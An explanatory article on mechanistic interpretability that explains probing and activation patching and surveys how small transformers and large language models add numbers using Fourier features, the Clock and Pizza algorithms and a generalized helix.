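# Computations inside language models that mathematics describes and everyday language does not

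## What does it mean to compute without words?

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but in between it works only with numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent and how the model transforms them. Researchers can often describe what they find in ordinary words, such as an internal signal for sentiment, grammatical number or refusing a request. Sometimes mathematics is a more natural way to describe it. The best-known example is a small network that adds numbers by rotating around circles, which takes a few lines of trigonometry to state and has no ready phrase in everyday language.

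These cases are relevant to a wider dispute about whether AI systems use concepts that people share or abstractions that are foreign to people. To follow the dispute, a reader needs to know the basic parts of a language model, a little trigonometry and two laboratory methods.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes how they process text. An algorithm first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. The model converts each token into a string of numbers, called its embedding, and a stack of layers transforms these strings step by step. The model uses the final result at the last position to predict the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Words appear only in the input and the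 output, because the layers between them operate on numbers.

An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer and one position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave an account of these lists that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, still use. On this account a layer never replaces an activation. It adds to it. Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have contributed so far:

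stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) are the two kinds of working part. An attention head moves information from the stream at one token position to the stream at another. An MLP works at a single position. It multiplies the activation by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result (the original transformer set negative values to zero), multiplies by a second table, and adds the resulting list of numbers back to the stream. For a sum such as 36 + 59, attention heads therefore have to bring both numbers to the position where the answer is due before an MLP there can combine them.

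Elhage and colleagues put the width of the residual stream at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single attention head often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions at a time, so different parts of the model can use different regions of the stream without disturbing one another. No single number in the stream has a special status. If one rotated the whole stream, along with all the weights that read from it and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before. The model can therefore represent a quantity along any direction in this space, or as a curve in any plane through it, and researchers who look at one number at a time can easily miss it.

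### Numbers as angles

Sine and cosine give a position on a circle as two numbers. If a clock's hour hand is one unit long and we measure its angle clockwise from twelve, the sine of the angle is how far the tip is to the right of the centre, and the cosine is how far it is above the centre. The pair (sine, cosine) is (0, 1) at twelve o'clock, (1, 0) at three and (0, −1) at six. Both numbers are needed because the tip is half a unit to the right at both one o'clock and five o'clock, and only the cosine differs.

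A clock's hour hand moves 30 degrees an hour and returns to its starting point after twelve hours, so its period is twelve. In the same way, we can assign a number n the angle 360° × n/T for any period T. The sine and cosine of that angle together make up a Fourier feature of n. A network needs only two directions in the residual stream to represent this feature, which serve as the horizontal and vertical axes of the circle.

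Numbers a whole period apart land on the same point of the circle, as 3 and 15 do on a 12-hour clock. The point therefore shows a number's place in the cycle but not its size. For whole numbers, a circle with period 10 shows the last digit, and a circle with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. Circles with periods 4 and 25 repeat as a pair only every 100 numbers, so together they can distinguish every whole number from 0 to 99, more than either could alone.

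Numbers can be added by turning around a circle, as the hour hand of a clock does. At nine o'clock the hand is 270 degrees past twelve. Five hours later it has turned another 150 degrees, for a total of 420, and subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 60 degrees, or two o'clock. Mathematicians call this modular addition, and researchers first worked out the rotating procedure in detail on this task.

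### Reading an activation and changing it

To test whether a model's activations hold some quantity, researchers usually start with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict the quantity from the activations. They collect activations for many inputs, label each with the correct value, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use what the probe finds, and that a flexible enough probe can compute the quantity itself from other information in the activations. One check for the second problem is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

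To learn what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the method in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers first run the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save the activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt but replace one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with its saved counterpart. If the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried something about the landmark. Repeating this layer by layer shows where in the model the difference between the prompts matters. The prompt that supplies the saved activations determines what the experiment can detect. If it were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same steps would locate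 where the model keeps track of the language.

Copying activations from a run with the right behaviour into a run without it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on them. Neither result implies the other, and if either of two parts can do a job, both will seem unnecessary when a researcher disables them one at a time. Researchers can also patch only part of an activation, such as the part along the directions a probe has identified, which is the natural test for a circle.

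Probing and patching can disagree sharply, as they do in a vision model that counts objects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes read the count accurately from the model's final-layer activations for the objects, but patching those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet patching changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a true/false probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B and deleted components from the model's activations. Deleting components that mattered only to the probe changed the model's output 6% of the time, compared with up to 27% for components that mattered to both the probe and the model. The probe's weights did not distinguish the two groups, so studying the probe more closely would not have shown which components the model used.

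### Human concepts or alien abstractions

People who debate what happens inside AI models tend to hold one of two views. The first is that a model's variables are human concepts, such as truth, sentiment or the capital of a country. The second is that they are alien abstractions, which the model uses but which match no concept that people think with. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 account of the opinions of an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, reports Olah's guess that concepts in networks get crisper as the networks improve, up to about human level, and beyond that stay crisp but become alien. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a shift across the layers of a single chess network, where probes for six human chess concepts lost accuracy from layer to layer. It summarizes the result as "early layers think like humans,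 late layers think like aliens", but the drop in accuracy is not enough to show that the late layers contain alien concepts.

If a probe fails to find a concept in a late layer, another probe might find it, and we still don't know what else the layer represents.

The division matters most in practice in the debate over models that reason in activations instead of text. Most current models work through hard problems by writing out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that people can read. In late 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues altered GPT-2, a small early model, so that its final activation is fed directly back as input without becoming a token. Quanta Magazine reports that the altered model, Coconut, scored 97% on a test with a large set of options, compared with 77.5% for ordinary chain of thought, and used about a third as many tokens. On elementary mathematics, however, it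 scored only 34%, compared with 43%. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, cautioned that models that don't have to reason in text might reason in ways that do not suit human thinking.

Critics call this untranslated medium "neuralese". The debate resumed in September 2026 over GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that sends its activations through some of its layers more than once. *The Specter Of Neuralese* reports the response of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said the depth of the computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The paper concludes from this that looping is another way to add layers, as developers have done for years. *Reflections on Neuralese* holds that most neuralese activations may have no compact and faithful rendering in natural language, and that they are about as hard to translate as activations at any layer of a transformer.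 If so, existing models already have this problem, because every transformer computes without words between one token and the next.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. They propose coining new words for the machine concepts outside the overlap, which may include whatever pattern lay behind the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. They concede that existing language may well be able to describe any such concept at length, but argue that people cannot easily discuss or combine ideas that take a paragraph to mention. They also apply the word "alien" to chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that researchers later taught to four top grandmasters.

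In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider a stronger case, in which a model represents distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Researchers might locate such a representation, describe its geometry and manipulate it, and still be unable to state its content. They accept that whether trained models contain any such representations is an empirical question. The usual methods are poorly suited to answering it, because probes need labels and people supply labels for things they can already name.

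"Alien" therefore covers everything from an idea that a grandmaster can learn in some lessons to one that nobody could ever express. Narrower definitions make the question easier to answer. A human concept is a variable for which competent speakers already have a word or short phrase. An alien abstraction is a variable that a model uses and for which people have no word or short description, including a formula. A variable with a one-line formula but no everyday word, such as the circles, fits neither definition.

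### What "nonverbal" and "mathematical" can mean

"Nonverbal" also has more than one meaning. It can mean that a variable, such as the cosine of a number's angle on a circle of period 6.3, has no everyday name. It can mean that the model cannot report the variable when asked. Or it can mean that no paraphrase of the procedure in ordinary language preserves the content of its mathematical description.

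A computation can be nonverbal in one of these ways and not in the others. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, while English has one. English speakers can still easily report the difference. Conversely, a variable with an ordinary name can fail to reach the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a language model gave the wrong answer, and in one setting a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 74% of the time. A procedure can also use quantities that have no names and still be easy to describe. For example, "move the clock hand forward five hours" is a fair description of adding two angles. Finding out what a model can report takes experiments, some of which use tools that turn activations into text.

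Mathematical descriptions of a network differ in strength. The weights are trivially a complete description, but Hewitt and colleagues observe that nobody accepts this as understanding. A useful description must be far shorter than the network. The easiest to obtain is a formula that fits the activations. For example, a researcher can record a model's activations for the numbers 0 to 99, fit a circle to them and measure how much of their variation the circle accounts for. Even if the fit is good, the model may not use the circle, just as it may not use the information a probe reads from its activations.

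A formula that can replace a component is better evidence. The researcher replaces the output of an MLP, for example, with the formula's output and checks that the model answers as well as before. If it does, the formula captures what that component contributes to the task, at least on the inputs tried. A proof about the network's behaviour can also cover inputs that were not tried. It shows from the weights that the network will answer correctly on every input in some range, or on at least a stated share of them. But a proof may not explain how the network gets its answers, because if the range is small enough, the result can be proved by running the network on every input.

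The known cases differ in how they are nonverbal and in how strongly the evidence supports their mathematical description. A small network that only does clock arithmetic has few possible inputs and few parts, so it is feasible to replace parts of it with the proposed formula, and even to prove that the formula is correct. A large language model has many more inputs and parts, and the evidence for a circle found in one may be little more than a good fit.

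## How does a small network add numbers by rotating around circles?

Adding hours on a clock is modular addition with a modulus of 12. For any modulus p, the sum of a and b is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The input is three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. At the equals sign, the network scores each of the 113 possible answers and predicts the one with the highest score. The network has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons, which are the numbers the MLP computes between its two tables of weights. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer the rest correctly. Each number arrived as an arbitrary symbol, so the input contained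 no information about circles or even the order of the numbers.

### The Clock algorithm, step by step

Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure that researchers now call the Clock algorithm from the network's weights and activations. It uses several circles, each with its own frequency k, the number of full turns the angle makes as a number runs from 0 to p. Each increase of 1 turns the angle by w = 2πk/p, where 2π is a full turn in radians, so the circle's period is p/k.

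The embedding first converts a and b into points on the circle, with coordinates cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The network now has to add the two angles, but it holds only their sines and cosines, and the cosine of a sum is not the sum of the cosines. Two identities from school trigonometry solve the problem:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

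The result is the point on the circle for a + b. The network does not have to compute the remainder separately, because a + b and a + b − p fall on the same point.

To get from this point to an answer, the network compares it with every candidate c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For a given candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store in its weights, so it can compute the score just by multiplying by fixed numbers and adding. The network then adds the scores from all its circles.

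Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 on the circle with frequency 1, where each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975, and the number 4 has cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The identities give

cosine of the sum: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223

sine of the sum: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.975

That point lies at 102.9°, two steps from zero, so the answer is 2. Here are the scores for every candidate on this circle and on the two others possible modulo 7.

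| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each circle picks out 2 by itself, but the lead over the runner-up is only 0.38. With all three circles it is 3.5.

### Why one circle is not enough

Modulo 113, a single circle barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 3.2° apart, and the cosine of 3.2° is 0.9985, so the right answer scores only about 0.0015 higher than its neighbours.

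A higher frequency moves neighbouring numbers further apart but brings other numbers close together. At frequency 14, numbers 8 apart nearly coincide, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of 113. Since 113 is prime, every frequency places the numbers on the same 113 points in a different order, so the smallest gap is always 0.0015.

However, the wrong answers that score almost as well as the right one differ from frequency to frequency. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores well at both, so a third circle has to lower its total. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. A network could also use one circle and magnify the tiny gap between the right answer and the best wrong one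 with very large weights, but the training procedure penalizes large weights.

### The evidence that the network works this way

The researchers first noticed how regular the weights were. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, can distinguish 56 frequencies at p = 113. Only six of them were strong in the embeddings, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The attention patterns and the neurons rose and fell at the same frequencies. This match is unlikely to be chance, but so far it shows only that a formula fits the network.

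Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, account for nearly all of the weights leading from the MLP to the scores, with a remainder under 0.55% of the total size. If the network runs the Clock algorithm, the MLP's activations along these directions should be proportional to cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). Nanda and colleagues found that those functions explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations. At frequency 14, for instance, the activation along the cosine direction was mostly 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb), which by the angle-addition identity is about 44·cos(w(a+b)).

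Each attention head divides its attention between a and b in proportions that follow a wave of one frequency. In two of the four heads, this proportion multiplies sines and cosines of the same frequency, giving the kind of products the trigonometric identities require. The other two heads make the embeddings larger. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula made of sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

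As a harder test, the researchers replaced parts of the network with the fitted formulas. Replacing those 433 neurons raised the loss (a measure of error in the predicted probabilities) by 3% and did not change accuracy. When they kept only the parts of each formula that correspond to cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), the loss fell by 77%. Replacing the final scores with a weighted sum of five cosines cut the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. These improvements suggest that the network's departures from the formulas are mostly noise. Deleting the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

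Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) describes the same method in a recurrent network, which, unlike a transformer, reads its input one token at a time and has no attention. That network used six frequencies, and removing any one of them left accuracy above 99%. Removing three reduced it to 87%, four to 28%, and all six to chance.

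### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock algorithm requires the network to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when multiplication is harder for the network to do. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and, in some of them, held the attention constant so that the attention layer could only mix a and b equally. These networks still learned the task, and many still placed the numbers on circles.

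In such a network the attention layer averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the line between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint lies inside the circle, hence the name "Pizza". Doubling its angle gives the angle of the sum. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 points towards 2, and doubling gives 4. The midpoint between 11 and 3 points towards 1, and doubling gives 2, which is 14 modulo 12. To double an angle the network needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t, and an MLP that sets negative numbers to zero can easily produce an absolute value. The score for candidate c comes out as

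|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. The factor is zero when a and b are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre of the circle, whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the signal is very weak when they are nearly opposite.

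Using several circles reduces the problem, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a constant-attention network, it had 32.8% accuracy, compared with 91.4% with three circles. A standard transformer restricted to three circles had 100% accuracy. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

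The researchers then blended constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like behaviour, and wider networks switched at a higher share. But many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. The account of addition as rotation is therefore based on a selected subset of the networks that solve this task.

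### What the MLP does

Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs, and Zhong and colleagues tried every input and confirmed that the angle doubles. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how hundreds of simple neurons double an angle.

They studied a constant-attention network with 512 neurons. Nearly every neuron works on one main frequency and has a phase φ, which fixes a direction in the plane of the circle. The neuron measures how far the midpoint lies along that direction and sets the result to zero if it is negative. It then adds to the candidates' scores a wave whose phase is almost exactly 2φ. The phases of the neurons lie roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

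∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

Here φ runs over a full turn, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the answer comes only from their sum, which differed from the true integral by only 3% to 5% on average. Of 151 networks trained from different starting weights, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all the relevant neurons. Within those 100, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the circles.

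Constant attention should lead to Pizza scores, yet the Clock formula fitted this network's overall scores better, explaining 98% of the variance against the Pizza formula's 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, weaker wave that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. This wave favours the right answer most strongly when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza algorithm is weakest.

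### One algorithm or several?

If a Pizza network can end up with Clock-like scores, the two may be the same algorithm, as Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined each group just before ReLU. The activations for all pairs of inputs formed a filled disc, the shape that midpoints make, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. A true Clock network would already have computed the angle sum at that point, so its activations would have formed a circle. They found the same result even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

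Most of the evidence from Nanda and colleagues still holds, because their strongest results concern the MLP's output and the final scores. The disagreement is over where the network multiplies. Their own measurements are consistent with the MLP doing much of the multiplication. The two attention heads that multiply cover only frequencies 35 and 52, so the products at the other three frequencies must arise later. ReLU can create them because it is nonlinear in a way that partly resembles squaring, and squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) produces a term containing cos(wa)·cos(wb).

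The networks still differ in how much their scores depend on the distance between a and b, even if they share a shape before ReLU. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less dependence, Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description that covers both. It rests on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be recovered from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. The circles give similar information. At p = 113, the circle with frequency 14 has a period of about 8.07, so it shows roughly the remainder after division by 8. Each circle narrows the answer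 to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. The remainders are approximate because 113 is prime. For the modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact remainders.

McCracken and colleagues tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Over a wide range of training settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted sums of sine waves and the networks remained accurate. They also proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, if four frequencies are chosen at random for p = 113, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer scores more than 0.4 above every other answer. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically. But some simple networks, with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, learn every possible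 frequency, and the researchers do not know why the others learn only a few.

### How training selects the frequencies

Small networks learning modular addition often answer the training examples perfectly long before they can answer any others, a pattern researchers call grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' main experiment, the network had memorized its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data but began to answer new pairs well only after about 10,000.

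Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure its growth by checking at each stage how well the network did with only its key frequencies. The circles formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. Performance then improved suddenly when the penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with the circles.

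In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine why one network settles on frequencies 14 and 35 and another on 2 and 9. They trained a network without attention to add modulo 23. Before training, each neuron's random weights are a weak mixture of all 11 possible frequencies, and after training nearly every neuron has only one. For a simplified version in which neurons square their input and start from small weights, they proved that the frequencies within a neuron grow separately. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and if its output phase is already close to twice its input phase, the same relation that Yip and colleagues found in trained networks. The frequency with the best starting combination of strength and phase increases its lead exponentially. The particular frequencies in a trained network therefore result from its random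 starting weights rather than from any property of arithmetic.

He and his colleagues also worked out how the neurons combine. Each neuron adds a useful wave to the scores along with some unwanted ones, and the unwanted waves mostly cancel when the phases are evenly spaced. If the spacing is perfect and every frequency is present, the scores follow an exact formula, with a spike at a + b and two false spikes, half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, the highest score would be at 8, with smaller spikes at 6 and 10.

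They also replaced ReLU with other nonlinear functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with absolute value or squaring, but fell to about 4%, which is chance level, with a function that preserves the sign of its input, such as cubing. The network therefore depends on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike.

*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the circles. If a network has learned that neither the order nor the grouping of the numbers affects their sum, its embeddings must lie along a closed curve that winds around several circles at once.

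### Turning a description into a proof

A mathematical description should make it easier to prove things about a network's behaviour. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a test of explanations. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, a researcher writes a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and computes an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation allows a high guarantee with little computation. If the explanation is bad, the guarantee is still true, but it is low or takes a lot of computation.

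Gross and colleagues tried this on a task other than modular addition. Their small transformers picked the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Running a network on all of its nearly 17 million inputs proves its accuracy exactly, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that treats the network's main pathways separately took about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and proved an accuracy of at least 95%. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation took even fewer operations, but the accuracy they guaranteed fell to 70% or below. This is because the explanation is slightly wrong everywhere, and a proof that doesn't account for how the small errors combine has to assume the worst case.

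The integration account of modular addition has the same problem. Yip and colleagues proved from the weights alone, without trying each pair of inputs, that the MLP's relative error is at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the circle. The measured error is less than a tenth of that. Their proof also limits only how much the MLP's output can differ from the integral, and does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their networks on a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects.

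A computer can quickly check all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, so such proofs are useful mainly for measuring how well we understand the network. By that measure, the account of the MLP is informative but incomplete, even though the formula fits closely.

### Exact identities, approximate networks

The angle-addition identities and the integral are exact, and the Clock algorithm with perfect sines and cosines would add every pair correctly for any modulus. The trained networks only approximate this mathematics. Their coefficients are slightly uneven, they estimate an integral with a limited number of rectangles, and 79 of the 512 neurons in the network modulo 113 do not fit a single frequency well. Five cosines explain 95% of the variance in that network's scores. Its answers can still be right, because the correct candidate only needs the highest score, and using several circles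 raises its score far enough above the others that errors of this size do not change the answer.

Networks with perfect accuracy can also use different methods. Differences in their frequencies hardly matter, but whether the attention layer or the MLP does the multiplying is more substantial, and networks without circular embeddings may work differently again. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Both use approximate remainders to narrow down the candidates, but as Zhong and colleagues stated them, they lead to different predictions about which pairs are hard for a network with only one circle left. A researcher who finds circles in another network therefore still has to test how that network uses them.

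## Do large language models add ordinary numbers in the same way?

Researchers have found that large language models represent numbers on circles as well as along a line. The line seems natural for ordinary addition, since each number is one step further along than the last. The circles are more surprising, because they suit clock arithmetic, where numbers return to zero, and ordinary sums do not wrap around. Large language models also learn to add mostly as a by-product of predicting text, rather than from a table of sums.

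### Rough size and exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93". The model has a single token for every number up to 520, so each answer was one token. It answered 99.74% of new sums correctly.

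Researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at earlier layers, to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was rarely right but often within 10 of the correct one.

The researchers also used the logit lens on the output of each MLP and attention layer separately. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. The attention output in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10. Many of the MLPs gave higher scores to every number near 108. When the researchers split the scores into waves, the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the MLPs also produced much longer waves. For this sum, the five strongest waves added together were enough to produce a peak at 108.

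The long and short waves each provide information that the other lacks. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave with period 520, the model gave the wrong answer about 96.5% of the time, but its answers clustered around the right one. A wave that long is nearly flat at the top, so it barely distinguishes the right answer from nearby numbers. When they kept only the wave with period 2, the model was right about whether the answer was odd or even 99.6% of the time, but that can't identify the answer because it only rules out half of all numbers.

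The researchers then filtered waves out of the layers' outputs, with the dividing line at a period of about 10. Removing the long waves from the MLPs cut accuracy to 36%, and the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Removing the short waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78%, and the errors were all smaller than 6. Accuracy stayed at 99% without the long waves in attention and at 98% without the short waves in the MLPs. However, removing the short waves from both kinds of layer lowered accuracy to 27%, compared with 78% for attention alone. The MLPs therefore do contribute to the remainder, but the attention layers can largely compensate when that contribution is removed.

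The model had learned its circles before the extra training. The same network trained only on sums, starting from random weights, reached 94.4% accuracy. It showed no strong short waves, and its wrong answers were typically off by one or two. GPT-2-small, a smaller version, got only 54% of sums right when trained this way, but 100% when its number embeddings were copied from the pretrained model and held fixed.

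The evidence from this study is weaker for models without extra training in addition. When given four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J and Phi-2 had waves with the same periods in their scores, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. Zhou and colleagues could not look inside GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or PaLM-2, but found that between 87% and 100% of these models' errors were also multiples of 10. Such errors are expected if the short waves work and the long ones fail. However, a child who forgets to carry makes the same mistake, so the errors alone are not enough to identify the method.

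### The generalized helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three general-purpose models, without further training, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J (6 billion weights) got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They began with GPT-J's activations for single numbers, taken after the first layer. These had strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. The numbers from 0 to 99 also spread out along a nearly straight line, which broke off abruptly at 100, so the researchers kept to numbers with one or two digits. They combined the line and the circles in one formula:

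helix(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number a. The first is a itself, and the other eight are Fourier features, a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a table of fitted weights that turns these nine values into a full activation, which in GPT-J is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each column of C is a direction in the residual stream. The first column is the direction in which the activation moves as a increases, and each later pair of columns gives the plane of one circle. The same table is used for every number, so the formula describes a hundred activations with nine directions and the values in B(a), which set how far to move along each direction.

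With a line and one circle, the formula would trace an ordinary helix, like the handrail of a spiral staircase. With four circles, the point turns in four planes at different speeds as it moves along the line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the resulting curve a generalized helix. On the circle with period 2, whole numbers fall on only two opposite points.

The researchers chose the periods partly by judgment. A period of 2 stood out when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361, and they kept it because later tests showed that it mattered. They included the wave with period 100 because it was strong and people write numbers in base 10.

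### Adding 37 and 46

With the Clock algorithm, the angles for 37 + 46 add up as follows.

| Period | Turn per step | Angle of 37 | Angle of 46 | Angle of the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 72° | 216° | Remainder 3 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 252° | 216° | 468° − 360° = 108° | Last digit 3 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 133.2° | 165.6° | 298.8° | 83, or 83 plus a multiple of 100 |

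The other circles help separate the answer from its neighbours, which are only 3.6° away on the last circle. If each candidate's score is the cosine of its angular distance from the answer, as in the small networks, 82 and 84 each score 0.998 on this circle, compared with 1 for 83. They score 0.81 on the circle with period 10, 0.31 on the circle with period 5, and −1 on the circle with period 2. If all four circles count equally, 83 has a total of 4 and its neighbours each have 1.12.

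The numbers 73 and 93 have totals almost as high as 83's. Ten steps make a whole number of turns on the three smaller circles, so only the largest circle lowers their totals, to 3.81 each. The number 183 is even harder to distinguish from 83, because a hundred steps make a whole number of turns on every circle. Only the straight-line component of the helix separates the two.

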